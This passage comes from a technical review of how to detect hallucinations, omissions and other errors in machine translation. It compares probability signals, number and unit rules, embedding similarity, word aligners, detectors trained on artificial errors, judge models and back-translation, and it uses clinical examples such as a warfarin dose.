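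Xu and colleagues got much better results from the pattern of source contributions. They first provoked hallucinations by misspelling words, changing capital letters or inserting a random token at the start of the source. In a normal translation, the source words that matter change as the model moves through the sentence, but in the provoked hallucinations a few source words, mostly near the beginning, dominated throughout. They trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters to recognize these patterns, using about 1,000 artificial examples. On the natural hallucinations, it reached an AUC of 91 for German–English and 97 for English–Chinese.

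The total contribution of the source was slightly higher in the provoked hallucinations than in normal translations, whereas Dale and colleagues had found that a low total was a good sign of output detached from the source. The two research groups calculated contributions differently, and only Dale and colleagues measured the total on natural hallucinations. The shifting pattern therefore looks like a safer signal than the total, although less evidence supports it.

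The classifier performed less well when hallucinations were rare. Xu and colleagues had the English–Chinese model translate 10,000 news sentences and checked the 20 translations that the classifier rated most suspicious. Nine were hallucinations. Counting only sentences that a sentence-similarity model also flagged raised precision to 89%, but the two detectors together flagged only nine sentences. The researchers did not read most of the 10,000 translations, so we don't know how many hallucinations the detectors missed.

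### Tests on language models

These three studies are dated because they used small systems trained only to translate. The German–English model of 2022 had about 77 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as a language model considered small today. Since 2025, researchers have tested probability, repeated runs and attention as warning signs in language models that translate, with mostly weaker results.

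Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues tried to find the wrong words in translations by Aya 23, a 35-billion-parameter language model (*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, 2025). Human annotators had marked about 5% of the words as errors. The researchers measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged words that are real errors, averaged over all flagging thresholds. Random guessing scored 0.05, as did the spread of the model's attention. Low probability under the model scored 0.08, and the best trained detector scored only 0.16. Disagreement between dropout runs had been the best internal signal on two older translation models, but it couldn't be tested on Aya, which has no dropout layers.

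An operator can still get varied translations from a language model by sampling. Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, drew ten samples per sentence from Tower, a 7-billion-parameter language model focused on translation. Uncertainty across the samples had a correlation of only 0.09 with translation quality, where 1 would be perfect. The output's probability had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.15 to 0.18 across nine language pairs. The test put probability at some disadvantage because it multiplied the token probabilities without correcting for length.

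A deeper problem is that a low probability often means only that there are several good ways to say something. The German "Ich werde anfangen" can become "I will begin" or "I will start", and a model that has seen both will split the probability between them. *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025) gives an example from Whisper, a speech recognition and translation model. When Whisper wrongly translated the Vietnamese for "giraffes" as "raccoons", every candidate had a low probability. The probabilities were also low elsewhere in the sentence, but there it was because a comma, "like" and "such as" would all have been acceptable.

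Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of the leading candidates whenever the model picks one of them. For speech translation from four languages, this raised the correlation with quality from 0.05–0.21 to 0.31–0.42. But it assumes that the leading candidates are all acceptable. In the kidney example, "Mantenga" (keep) had a probability of 0.48 and "Suspenda" (stop) 0.31. The method would count both as leading candidates and give "Mantenga" a score of 0.79. It reduces false alarms over synonyms, but here it would make a dangerous error harder to detect.

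The 2026 method replaces the addition with an extra output layer trained to score each word independently, so several words can score highly at once. On Tower's own translations, the method had a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.57 with quality, as scored by another automatic metric rather than by people.

Attention has proved useful in combination with probability. A model's attention heads are parallel components that each compute their own attention weights. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) found that a few of these heads put less weight on the preceding token when the model writes something false. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B answered that Henry VIII was holding a falcon in a portrait where he holds gloves and a dagger, one head's weight on the preceding token dropped sharply at the word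 "falcon".

The researchers combined this weight with the token probabilities and tested the combination on translation and other tasks. They scored each method by how much average quality improved when they discarded the outputs it rated most doubtful. For Llama's translations, an earlier attention-only method scored 0.18, probability alone 0.40 and the combination 0.45, so most of the signal evidently came from probability.

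The combination added 0.3% to the running time. Methods that used repeated sampling added between 425% and 820%, raising the average time per output from 1.2 seconds to between 6 and 11 seconds. That delay would be hard to accept for every sentence in a live conversation, though it might be tolerable for a few that a faster method had already flagged.

None of these four studies measured how much the source contributed to a language model's translation, so the signal that worked best for Xu and colleagues has not yet been tested in a comparable way on the kind of model that newer AI interpreters use.

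### Confident output that ignores the source

Every probability in the formula depends on both the source and the words already written. If the model understands little of the source, the probability depends almost entirely on the words already written. It then mostly measures whether the sentence reads well in the target language, so a fluent but invented translation can score very well.

This is most likely when the source language is rare in the training data and the target language is common. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) studied translation into English from Sinhala, one of Sri Lanka's official languages. They trained a separate detector on Sinhala sentences paired with deliberately corrupted English translations. On artificial errors of this kind, the detector had an AUC of 97, compared with 88 for log-probability. When they searched for the best weighting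 of the detector, log-probability and sentence similarity, log-probability received a weight of zero.

They then ran the detector on real output from eight translation systems, none of them a general-purpose language model. Each system translated the same 1,485 sentences, and the detector flagged between 51 and 433 of its translations. Depending on the system, 33% to 45% of the flagged translations were not among the system's least confident 30%, as measured by log-probability. A monitor that used log-probability alone would have missed these, even if it had raised an alarm for 30% of all sentences. However, no human checked the flagged translations, and the detector is known to flag some harmless synonyms, so some of the missed translations were probably correct.

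In Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's study, better translation systems produced fewer suspicious sentences, but the share that log-probability would miss did not clearly change. For the system with the fewest flags, 23 of the 51 flagged translations had an ordinary log-probability, and the share was the same for the system with the most flags. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke conclude that the suspicious output of strong systems is largely output that the system is confident about, which is a stronger claim than their counts support.

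This weakness affects the users who most need a monitor, such as speakers of Kanuri or Nigerian Fulfulde. Commercial models working in these languages have turned public health advice into statements about toes and prayer mats, so a high probability would be little reassurance.

### What users of a commercial service can see

Attention weights and source contributions are available only to someone who runs the model, and many commercial services don't provide token probabilities either. A clinic that uses such a service can still send the same sentence several times and compare the translations. This costs more and takes longer, and if the service always selects the most probable token, the translations will normally be identical whether they are right or wrong.

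A clinic can also run an open model alongside the service, feed it the source and the service's translation, and read off the probability the open model assigns to each word. Dinh and Niehues tested this with Tower on other systems' translations of biomedical texts, which human annotators had rated. Across seven language pairs, plain probability had an average correlation of 0.10 with the human ratings. The extra output layer reached 0.33, compared with 0.20 for COMET Kiwi, a trained QE model. To add that layer in the same way, a clinic would need the open model's training data, which few developers publish.

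## Checks that compare the translation with its source

A clinic that receives only the finished translation from a commercial service can still compare it with what the speaker said. Simple rules can do this with very little computation. Neural networks that represent meaning, link words in the translation to words in the source, or mark wrong words need more computation, but they catch errors that the rules miss.

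### Fixed rules

In an invented example, a doctor says, "Take 5 mg of warfarin once a day and do not take ibuprofen." The AI interpreter produces "Tome 50 mg de warfarina una vez al día y tome ibuprofeno." The patient hears ten times the dose of a blood thinner, and an instruction to take ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely. Six common rules give these results:

| Rule | Result for this sentence | Faults it can catch | Sound translations it may flag |
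|---|---|---|---|
| Length ratio | Pass: 13 words became 12 | Long additions, cut-off output | "Hasta luego" for "Bye", which is twice as long |
| Language identification | Pass: the output is Spanish | Untranslated text, wrong language | Names that are the same in both languages |
| Repeated phrases | Pass | Output stuck in a loop | A speaker who repeats themselves |
| Matching numbers | Alarm: 5 became 50 | Changed or missing doses and dates | "15:00" for "3 p.m." |
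| Matching names | Pass, if the rule allows "warfarina" for "warfarin" | Missing or swapped names | "Paracetamol" for "acetaminophen" |
| Refusal phrases | Pass | Apologies and comments from the model | A speaker's own apology |

Only the number rule raises an alarm. If the dose had been right, the sentence would have passed all six rules and the patient would still have heard "take ibuprofen". The clinic could add a rule that the output must contain a negation whenever the source does, but it too would raise false alarms, because "evite el ibuprofeno" ("avoid ibuprofen") is a correct translation with no negation.

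The length rule works best with a generous limit. *Mitigating Hallucinations in AI-Powered Translation* (Beregovaya and Yanishevsky) gives the example of 20 words that become 200, which almost certainly means that the model invented something. Tighter limits catch more but also remove good translations. *SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) tested a filter for training data that rejected a sentence pair if one side was more than 1.3 times as long as the other. Together with a language check and a cap on sentence length, it removed 11.3 million of 48.2 million English–German pairs. Replacing the length limits with detectors for specific faults removed only 6.5 million pairs and produced a system that translated better, so many of the pairs that the length limits removed were probably sound.

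Rules that work for one pair of languages may fail for another. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, looked for translation errors in a set of maths problems in eleven languages. One rule compared how much of the text each sentence took up, and another counted the most repeated word. Both flagged sound translations as readily as damaged ones. The first rule is unreliable for Thai, which does not mark where sentences end, and the second is unreliable for heavily inflected languages, where a repeated word can appear with several different endings.

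### Numbers and units

A number rule extracts the figures from both texts and compares them. Raunak and colleagues first removed the separators, so that "2,470" and "2470" would match, and allowed for different time and date formats. In speech, the rule also has to match number words, such as "five" and "cinco". Large numbers need more care. Chinese counts in units of ten thousand, so 1.2 million becomes "120万". Models often get these conversions wrong. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates of up to 20% for large units when Llama 3.1 8B translated between Chinese and English.

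A larger model does not reliably solve the problem. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026) points out that in Tang and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did much better than the 8-billion version on fractions and decimals, but worse on ratios and formulae.

A translation can match the figures in its source and still get the unit wrong. Google's system translated advice to "stay 6 feet apart" into German as "6 Meter", more than three times the distance. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a legal example in which a 200-acre piece of land became 200 hectares in Danish, about two and a half times as large.

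Raunak and colleagues wrote a rule to detect mistranslated units of measurement. For each English unit, they listed the acceptable German translations, and the rule raised an alarm if none of them appeared in the output. They ran it on a million translations and checked 100 of the alarms by hand. Of these, 72% were real errors. Many of the false alarms came from loose expressions, such as cameras that watch "every inch" of a street, where the German had "every centimetre". When they applied the rule only to units that followed a number, the share of real errors rose to 94%. Some of the remaining false alarms came from fires measured in acres, which the German gave in "Morgen", a similar unit missing from the list. After they corrected the list, all 100 alarms in the next sample were real errors.

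They accepted more misses to get this precision. They also counted every conversion as an error, even a correct one such as "16 km" for "10 miles", because they did not trust translation models to do arithmetic. A clinic that wants its interpreter to convert pounds into kilograms would have to calculate the expected value and check the translation against it.

Raunak and colleagues used similar rules for currencies, web addresses, repetition and missing content to check 100,000 English sentences that commercial services had translated into German in January 2021. The rules flagged 318 of Google's translations, 54 of Amazon's and 25 of Microsoft's. Those systems are long out of date, but the counts show how few alarms carefully written rules can raise. A human could check even Google's rate of about three alarms per thousand sentences without much trouble.

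Number rules miss omissions that leave every figure unchanged, as Beesetty found by accident. One maths problem said that a man's dogs each had "13 puppies with spots" and asked what percentage of all the animals had spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots", which changed the correct answer from 89% to 11%. In a clinic, an AI interpreter could similarly shorten "two tablets with food" to "two tablets". The number rule did catch a different omission, in which the Chinese text said that all the apartments were vacant instead of eight in each complex.

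### Comparing meaning with embeddings

Developers train embedding models on translated sentence pairs, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar lists of numbers, whatever the language. The monitor can then compare the source's embedding $u$ with the translation's embedding $v$ by calculating their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

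The cosine similarity of the two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If each sentence had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The monitor raises an alarm when the similarity falls below a threshold.

This method had beaten log-probability on the German–English hallucinations of 2022. The same research group then tested it in 18 translation directions. For *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), professional translators labelled hallucinations and omissions in each direction. Ten directions were between English and Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish. Six were between English and Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, which have much less training data, and two were between Spanish and Yoruba. The translations came from a small version of NLLB, Meta's model for 200 languages. The model rarely hallucinated,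 so the researchers favoured suspicious translations when choosing what to label. Each direction has only 144 to 197 examples.

Some of their English–Spanish examples show what affects the similarity score. LaBSE, the embedding model from the earlier test, gave these values:

| Source | Spanish output | Verdict of the translators | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kemet." | "Kemet." | Correct | 1.00 |
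| "Jeez." | "Dios mío" ("my God") | Correct | 0.48 |
| Two sentences about the discovery of a tomb | Only the first sentence | Large omission | 0.79 |
| Televisions are made "in a way" to please the public | "In a way" is missing | Small omission | 0.89 |
| "Oh" | "Why don't you do it?" | Hallucination | 0.29 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the monitor would flag the invented question and narrowly catch the missing sentence. It would also stop "Dios mío", which is a good translation. This matters for live conversation, which is full of short, informal remarks with several possible translations.

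The larger problem is that embeddings work poorly for the languages where translation is worst. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) lists results by language. For detecting hallucinations, the embedding model LaBSE had an average AUC of 89 in the five widely used languages, about the same as log-probability (88). For Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba paired with English, LaBSE's average fell to 66, compared with 70 for log-probability. An embedding model trained on little Kashmiri cannot represent a Kashmiri sentence accurately, so the similarity it computes between that sentence and its English translation is a poor measure of whether the translation is correct.

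Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, tried newer embedding models on the same data. For each model, they picked the threshold that worked best on German and English, then used it for the other 16 directions. These thresholds worked well for Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish but not for the low-resource languages. OpenAI's embedding model had an AUC of 88 for the widely used languages and 62 for the others. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so adjusting the threshold would not have solved the problem.

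Benkirane and colleagues also asked language models whether each translation contained a hallucination. For the widely used languages, Llama 3 70B clearly beat BLASER-QE, a quality estimator that had been the best detector on HalOmi. Llama's correlation with the human labels was 0.16 higher, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the low-resource languages, the best language model was only about as good as BLASER-QE. All these models are now old, and results for single languages are unreliable because some directions contain very few hallucinations, such as English–Russian with five.

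Another option is an inference model, which reads the two texts together and estimates whether each follows from the other. Its main attraction is that it should catch lost negations, since "take ibuprofen" does not follow from "do not take ibuprofen". Dale and colleagues introduced this method for translation in 2022. On HalOmi, their inference model had an AUC of 79 for finding either hallucinations or omissions in the widely used languages, slightly below LaBSE's 83. For the low-resource languages, its AUC fell to 52, close to guessing. HalOmi has no separate results for lost negations.

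### Why similarity scores miss small additions

An embedding describes the whole sentence, so one extra word barely changes it. In a simplified model, the embedding is the average of the vectors for the individual words. Suppose that 20 correctly translated words average out to exactly the embedding of the source. The system then adds a 21st word whose vector has the same length but is at right angles to the rest, which makes it as unrelated as possible. The similarity becomes:

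$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{20^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.999$$

If the system added ten such words, all pointing the same way, the similarity would still be 0.89. Real additions usually fit the topic, so they change the score even less. In early experiments, Vasileva and Sim found that LaBSE could not reliably detect the small, plausible additions that language models make, such as "North Korea's" in place of "its", so they switched to a method that examines each word.

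### Linking words across the two texts

A word aligner links each word of the translation to the source word it most likely came from. It computes an embedding for every word in its context and pairs the words whose embeddings are most similar. Output words with no link may be additions, and source words with no link may be omissions. Raunak and colleagues used unlinked source words to find missing content. In one case, the source described an arrest "on May 30" and continued for two more lines. Google's German translation stopped at "am 30.", perhaps because the full stop that German puts after the day of the month looked like the end of the sentence.

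Aligners can miss errors because their developers designed them for correct translations. If "cat" becomes "dog", many aligners still link the two words, because they have to match "dog" to some source word. Huang and colleagues added an artificial "null" word to each text, at a distance equal to the median distance between real words. An output word can link to the null word when no source word is a good match. On HalOmi, this raised the average AUC for hallucinations to 79, from 72 for the best ordinary aligners. The method also scored 79 for omissions. LaBSE scored 78 for hallucinations and 72 for omissions.

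The null word also made it possible to tell hallucinations from omissions, which a single similarity score cannot do. This would help the person checking an alarm decide whether to look for a phrase added to the translation or one missing from it. But the method relies on LaBSE's embeddings, and its AUC for detecting hallucinations in the low-resource languages was only 67.

Vasileva and Sim's method, CheckAlign, raises an alarm only when two or more words in a row have no link to the source. They also tried runs of three but reported results for two. The table gives their results as miss rates and false alarm rates, converted from precision and recall (the share of faults caught). Two of the sets contain only faulty translations, so they have no false alarm rate.

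| Faults in the test set | Faulty segments | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly refusals and explanations | 54 of 4,901 | 0% | About 0.1% |
| Artificial prefixes, such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation" | 695 of 695 | 0% | – |
| Partial additions from an automatic editing system | 22 of 44 | 5% | 5% |
| Additions of a word or two | 22 of 197 | 23% | 34% |
| Hallucinations from the older German–English system | 380 of 380 | 39% | – |
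| Various additions seen during product development | 239 of 955 | 66% | 44% |

The excellent result in the first row comes from an easy test. Vasileva and Sim took the faulty segments from translations that people had rated at 10 or less out of 100, and the sound ones from translations rated at 100. In real use, many translations fall between these extremes. The test in the last row is closer to everyday work, and its result is far worse, with almost half of the sound translations flagged. That test includes Chinese, Japanese and Russian, while Vasileva and Sim had tuned their aligner for English and Italian, which may explain part of the difference.

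CheckAlign found 17 of the 22 small additions but raised 59 false alarms. The five it missed were single words, such as the "breathtaking" view. Flagging single words would have raised too many false alarms to be useful. Only three of the 59 false alarms came from helpful expansions of the "New South Wales" kind, and most of the rest came from ordinary differences between languages. In one, children "get" 56 pieces with a toy train set, which was translated into Italian as "avranno a disposizione" ("will have at their disposal"). The aligner failed to link all three Italian words to "get". In another, "keeping our fingers crossed" became fingers crossed "e speriamo" ("and we hope"), and even Vasileva and Sim were unsure whether to call that an addition.

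A clinic could not send a third of its correctly translated sentences to an interpreter, so at this setting CheckAlign is better at catching refusals, prefixes and long additions than subtle additions. It would be little help with the warfarin sentence, where "50" would probably link to "5". The missing "no" leaves one unlinked word in the source, but CheckAlign looks for unlinked words in the translation.

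### Detectors trained on deliberate errors

A developer can train a model to recognise errors directly instead of inferring them from missing links. This requires thousands of examples with the wrong words marked. Natural errors are too rare to supply these easily, so developers usually create examples by adding errors to good translations.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke did this for Sinhala and English, in the study whose detector found suspicious translations that log-probability had missed. They started with 7,500 pairs of matching sentences and damaged the English in five ways:

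- They replaced a name, place or date with another of the same type.
- They replaced a word with its opposite.
- They swapped the subject and object, so that "the manager contacted the client" became "the client contacted the manager".
- They changed a whole number.
- They had a translation model rewrite the sentence with a high degree of randomness, and kept only versions that differed clearly from the original.

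Many sentences were damaged in two ways. A program then compared each damaged sentence with the original and labelled the words that differed. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke used these labels to train mDeBERTa, a fairly small multilingual model whose original training included spotting replaced words. The trained model takes the Sinhala and English together as input and estimates the probability that each English token is wrong.

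On sentences outside its training data, the detector reached a token-level F1 of 0.841. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of wrong tokens caught, where 1 is perfect. About one in six flagged tokens was correct, and the detector missed about one in six wrong tokens. It did best on opposites (0.934) and changed numbers (0.933), and worst on swapped subjects and objects (0.804), where every word still has a counterpart in the source. The result for numbers is encouraging because embeddings and aligners are weak on them, but numbers made up only a small part of the data.

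Damaged English often sounds slightly odd, so a detector trained in this way might learn to spot odd English without using the Sinhala at all. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke tested for this by pairing each English sentence with the wrong Sinhala source. The results show that the detector does depend on the source. With the wrong source, it flagged every sentence, including all the undamaged translations, compared with 4.5% of undamaged translations when the source was right. The AUC for whole sentences therefore fell from 97 to 54, which is close to guessing.

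A second detector, trained on the English alone, still reached an AUC of 85. The damaged sentences evidently contain many clues unrelated to the source. A fluent mistranslation by a good system may contain none of them, so the first detector's score of 97 probably overstates how well it would do on real errors.

The false alarm rate of 4.5% would mean 44 false alarms among the clinic's 980 correctly translated segments, and the rate is also likely to rise in practice. The undamaged sentences in the test were the same translations that the program had used to derive its labels. The training data often marked harmless synonyms, such as "stated" for "said", as errors, and a real translation system uses synonyms all the time. Spoken Sinhala also often leaves out the subject. English needs one, so the system has to insert a word such as "he", which the detector may flag.

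Omissions are a more serious gap because the detector marks only words that are present in the English, and its training labels did not include deletions. A similar detector for Spanish might flag "50 mg" in the warfarin sentence, but it would not have been trained to detect the missing "no".

### Whether artificial errors prepare a detector for real ones

No human checked the Sinhala detector's alarms on real translations, but Obeysekara and Jayatilleke partly checked them using LaBSE similarity scores. Of 129 translations that the detector flagged from one system, 36 also had low similarity to the source. The other 93 could be subtle errors or false alarms.

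A clinic that chose its monitor by testing it on artificial errors could easily pick the wrong one, because detectors can rank differently on artificial and natural errors. In HalOmi, Dale and colleagues made NLLB produce extra errors by weakening the connections through which it draws on the source, and had translators label the results in the same way as the natural ones. Log-probability detected natural hallucinations better than source contribution did, with an AUC of 79 against 74, but was worse on the artificial ones, at 72 against 83. The best detector of natural omissions had an AUC of 77, which dropped to 62 on artificial ones.

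This experiment was about how to test detectors, and the evidence on how to train them is more mixed. In 2023, Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier on provoked hallucinations, and it worked very well on natural ones. But the provoked hallucinations were the translation model's own output, and the classifier used that model's internal values. In a closer comparison, Vasileva and Sim trained their in-house QE model further on artificial additions in 13 language pairs, then tested it on real output. It caught 80% of the faults in the set made up mostly of refusals and explanations, 36% of the partial additions and 18% of the additions of a word or two, with very few false alarms. They did not report how the model performed before the extra training, so it is unclear how much the artificial examples helped.

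Training on artificial errors therefore seems to be enough for detecting obvious faults, but nobody has shown that it works for subtle ones. A clinic can test this for its own languages by having bilingual staff label past translations, though this takes a lot of work. If 2% of segments are faulty, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 faulty ones, which is enough to distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 80%, but not from one of 30%.

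## Quality estimators, judge models and second translations

Developers can train a detector on human ratings of real translations instead of on artificial errors. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly research event, collects and publishes such ratings, which developers use to train quality estimation (QE) models. A newer option is to prompt a judge model to score a translation or mark its errors.

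### How a QE model learns from human ratings

WMT's annotators have mostly used two schemes. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they mark each faulty stretch of text, known as an error span, and give it a category and a severity. A formula then converts these labels into a score. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), they mark error spans and severities but not categories, then rate the whole translation from 0 to 100.

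To train a QE model, a developer usually starts with a multilingual language model, feeds it each source and translation together, and has it output a number. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the average squared gap between its predictions and the human ratings:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{q}_i - q_i)^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the human rating of translation $i$, $\hat{q}_i$ is the model's prediction, and $N$ is the number of rated translations. Suppose an annotator gave the kidney sentence with "Mantenga" a 30 and the model predicted 85. The squared gap would be 3,025, and training would lower the prediction. After training on many thousands of examples, the model can score translations that nobody has rated.

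A model that marks errors needs a further output, such as a label for each word. The widely used model xCOMET gives both a score and error spans. Google built two separate models for WMT's 2025 campaign from its open language model Gemma 3, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues describe in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. One predicts a score, and the other lists error spans with their severities and categories.

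Human ratings of translations are noisy. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. For a typical translation, the ten scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points out of 100, so with a threshold of 70, many sentences would pass or fail depending on who rated them. A judge model that scored each translation ten times varied by only 3 points, although consistent scores can still be wrong.

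Noisy ratings may also limit what a model can learn. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, tried training Cohere's translation model to find errors with human labels alone, but it barely improved. They suspected the annotation was inconsistent and switched to labels from a strong judge model. But a model trained this way will probably also learn to miss the errors the judge misses.

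### How a judge model marks errors

The simplest judge prompt, from a family called GEMBA, supplies the source and the translation and asks for a score from 0 to 100. Other prompts ask for a list of errors. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, split the job into three prompts for the same model, GPT-4.1 mini:

- The accuracy prompt includes the source and the translation, and asks for changed, invented or missing content.
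- The fluency prompt includes only the translation and asks for language mistakes.
- The consistency prompt includes the whole translated document and asks whether any name or term changes partway through.

For each error, the judge returns the faulty words, a category, a short reason and a severity from 1 to 4. The software adds up the severities and puts a minus sign in front of the total. A segment with no errors scores 0. For the warfarin sentence, a good judge should mark "50 mg" in the translation and "do not" in the source, both at severity 4, for a score of −8. Because the judge can mark words in the source, it can report omissions, which the Sinhala detector could not do.

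The consistency prompt changed whether a segment counted as error-free in only 0.7% of cases. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in keeping track of names across long documents.

The best judges now find errors about as well as professional linguists do. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, collected 600 English–Russian translations and had three experts mark each one. They used two of the experts as the standard and compared everyone else with them:

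| Who marked the errors | Share of the experts' errors found | Share of marks that matched an expert's | Share of severe errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 65.3% |
| Ordinary WMT annotators | 12.3% | 61.9% | 26.6% |
| xCOMET-XXL, a trained model | 18.3% | 36.4% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4, one request | 51.5% | 46.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, merged by Claude | 60.3% | 45.8% | 82.0% |

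The experts matched less than half of each other's marks, so a mark that matches neither expert's may still be a real error. The merged judges still missed 18% of the severe errors.

The examples in the prompt also affect the results. GPT-5.2 found 31% of the errors with no worked examples and 40% with two that several experts had agreed on. Examples from ordinary WMT annotations made its overall results slightly worse than no examples did. Some models mark far too much text as wrong. For example, only 17% of DeepSeek-V3.2's marks matched an expert's.

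Small models that a clinic could run on its own computers have the same problem. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-as-Experts*, found that models given a longer list of error types caught more errors but raised more false alarms. Their best version of Qwen3 8B varied the list from sentence to sentence. It caught nearly 70% of the wrong words in Chinese–English translations, but its F1 of 34 implies that only about 22% of the words it flagged were wrong.

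### WMT results in 2025 and 2026

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models did well at ranking whole translation systems, but older metrics that compare the output with a human translation were better at scoring single segments. The evaluation systems struggled to find errors without marking too much text, and their performance varied across languages.

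The 2026 campaign reversed the result for single segments. The Tencent team reproduces the official scores for eight translation directions. The measure is the correlation, across pairs of translations, between the difference in their automatic scores and the difference in their human scores, so a perfect score would be 1.

| Evaluator | Needs a human translation? | Correlation for segments |
|---|---|---|
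| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 |
| COMET22 | Yes | 0.610 |
| chrF, which counts shared letter sequences | Yes | 0.601 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with a GEMBA prompt | No | 0.510 |
| COMET Kiwi (2022) | No | 0.426 |

This matters for live monitoring, which has to work without reference translations. The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the prompt. Tencent's more detailed prompt raised Gemini's correlation only to 0.744, while Llama 3.3, an older model, was far behind. COMET Kiwi is four years old, so its low score is weak evidence of what a newly trained QE model could do.

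A clinic cannot work out from a correlation how many errors its monitor will miss. In 2026, WMT added a more relevant task, in which systems decide whether each segment is free of errors. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an entry to this task that uses a judge based on GPT-5.4, which returns a score without reasoning or a list of errors. Garland and Berger could not know how strict the human annotators would be, so they chose a prompt whose accuracy changed little when they moved the threshold slightly.

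Locating the exact errors in a translation remains difficult for less common varieties of a language. At AlexandriaX-2026, a competition on Arabic dialects, the winning system scored 0.498 out of 1. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) attributes most of its remaining mistakes to missed errors and imprecise boundaries. *Enemray* (2026) used the same task to test language models on 274 translations into Hassaniya, the Arabic of Mauritania. One model marked 227 of them as error-free, while another marked only 19. A clinic's choice of judge model could therefore determine whether the monitor flags nearly all translations or only a small share.

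### Back-translation and disagreement

A monitor can also look for errors by producing more translations. In back-translation, a system translates the output back into the source language, and the monitor compares the result with the original. Users sometimes do this by hand. Back-translation would have exposed the error in the Kansas traffic stop, where "search" was translated back as "find".

The kidney sentence shows how back-translation can hide an error. "Mantenga el medicamento" could come back as "Hold the medicine", which matches what the doctor said, although the patient would understand "keep taking it". The ambiguity of "hold" that caused the error also conceals it. A language model may also repair a damaged sentence during back-translation by guessing the original.

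Back-translation can make a correct translation look wrong, too. The correct "Suspenda el medicamento" might come back as "Stop taking the medicine", which shares few words with the original English. The system that translates the sentence back can also make a mistake.

Another method is to have several systems translate the same source and flag any version that differs from the rest. This works when the systems make different mistakes. If three systems all wrongly output "Mantenga", the monitor raises no alarm, and if only two do, it flags the third system's correct translation, "Suspenda".

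Harmless differences in wording cause further false alarms, just as they did when Metzger and colleagues compared machine translations of Pali with human ones.

### Five signals tested on Pali scripture

The most direct comparison of these methods comes from Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3 each translated 15,493 Pali passages into English, producing 46,479 translations. Metzger deliberately avoided the strongest models so that there would be enough errors to study. He tested five signals that don't require a human translation:

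- **Source novelty** measures how unusual the Pali passage is. It rises with rare words and letter sequences, and falls with stock phrases and similarity to other passages.
- **Embedding distance** compares the meaning of the Pali with that of the English.
- **Disagreement** measures how far a translation's embedding lies from the average of the other two models' translations.
- **Back-translation** has GPT-5.5 turn the English back into Pali, then counts the letter sequences it shares with the original. The prompt tells the model not to reconstruct the unseen source.
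- **Judge scores** are the average of three GEMBA scores, from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

To measure how well the signals worked, Metzger selected 3,000 translations, including the 500 riskiest according to a preliminary score. With the help of an existing human translation for each, a panel of three language models labelled 207 as major errors, 337 as minor errors and 2,456 as valid. Weighted to represent the whole collection, these counts imply major errors in 2.9% of translations.

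The panel was the same three models that supplied the judge scores, so the scores and labels were likely to agree closely. As a check, Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the translations himself. He chose many of them because they were difficult or the signals conflicted, and found 91 major errors.

| Share reviewed, riskiest first | Major errors caught, panel's labels | Reviewed translations with a major error | Major errors caught, human labels | Reviewed translations with a major error |
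|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.4% | 82.0% | 24.2% | 88.0% |
| 10% | 81.6% | 56.3% | 47.3% | 86.0% |
| 20% | 94.7% | 32.7% | 73.6% | 67.0% |

Part of the reason the human-labelled results look much worse is that a 10% review was too small to catch every major error. It covered 50 of the 500 translations, so even a perfect ranking could have caught only 50 of the 91 major errors, or 55%. The judges caught 43. AUC, a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the number reviewed, was 97 with the panel's labels and 92 with the human ones. With a 20% review, a perfect ranking could have caught every major error in the human-labelled set, but the judges missed 26%.

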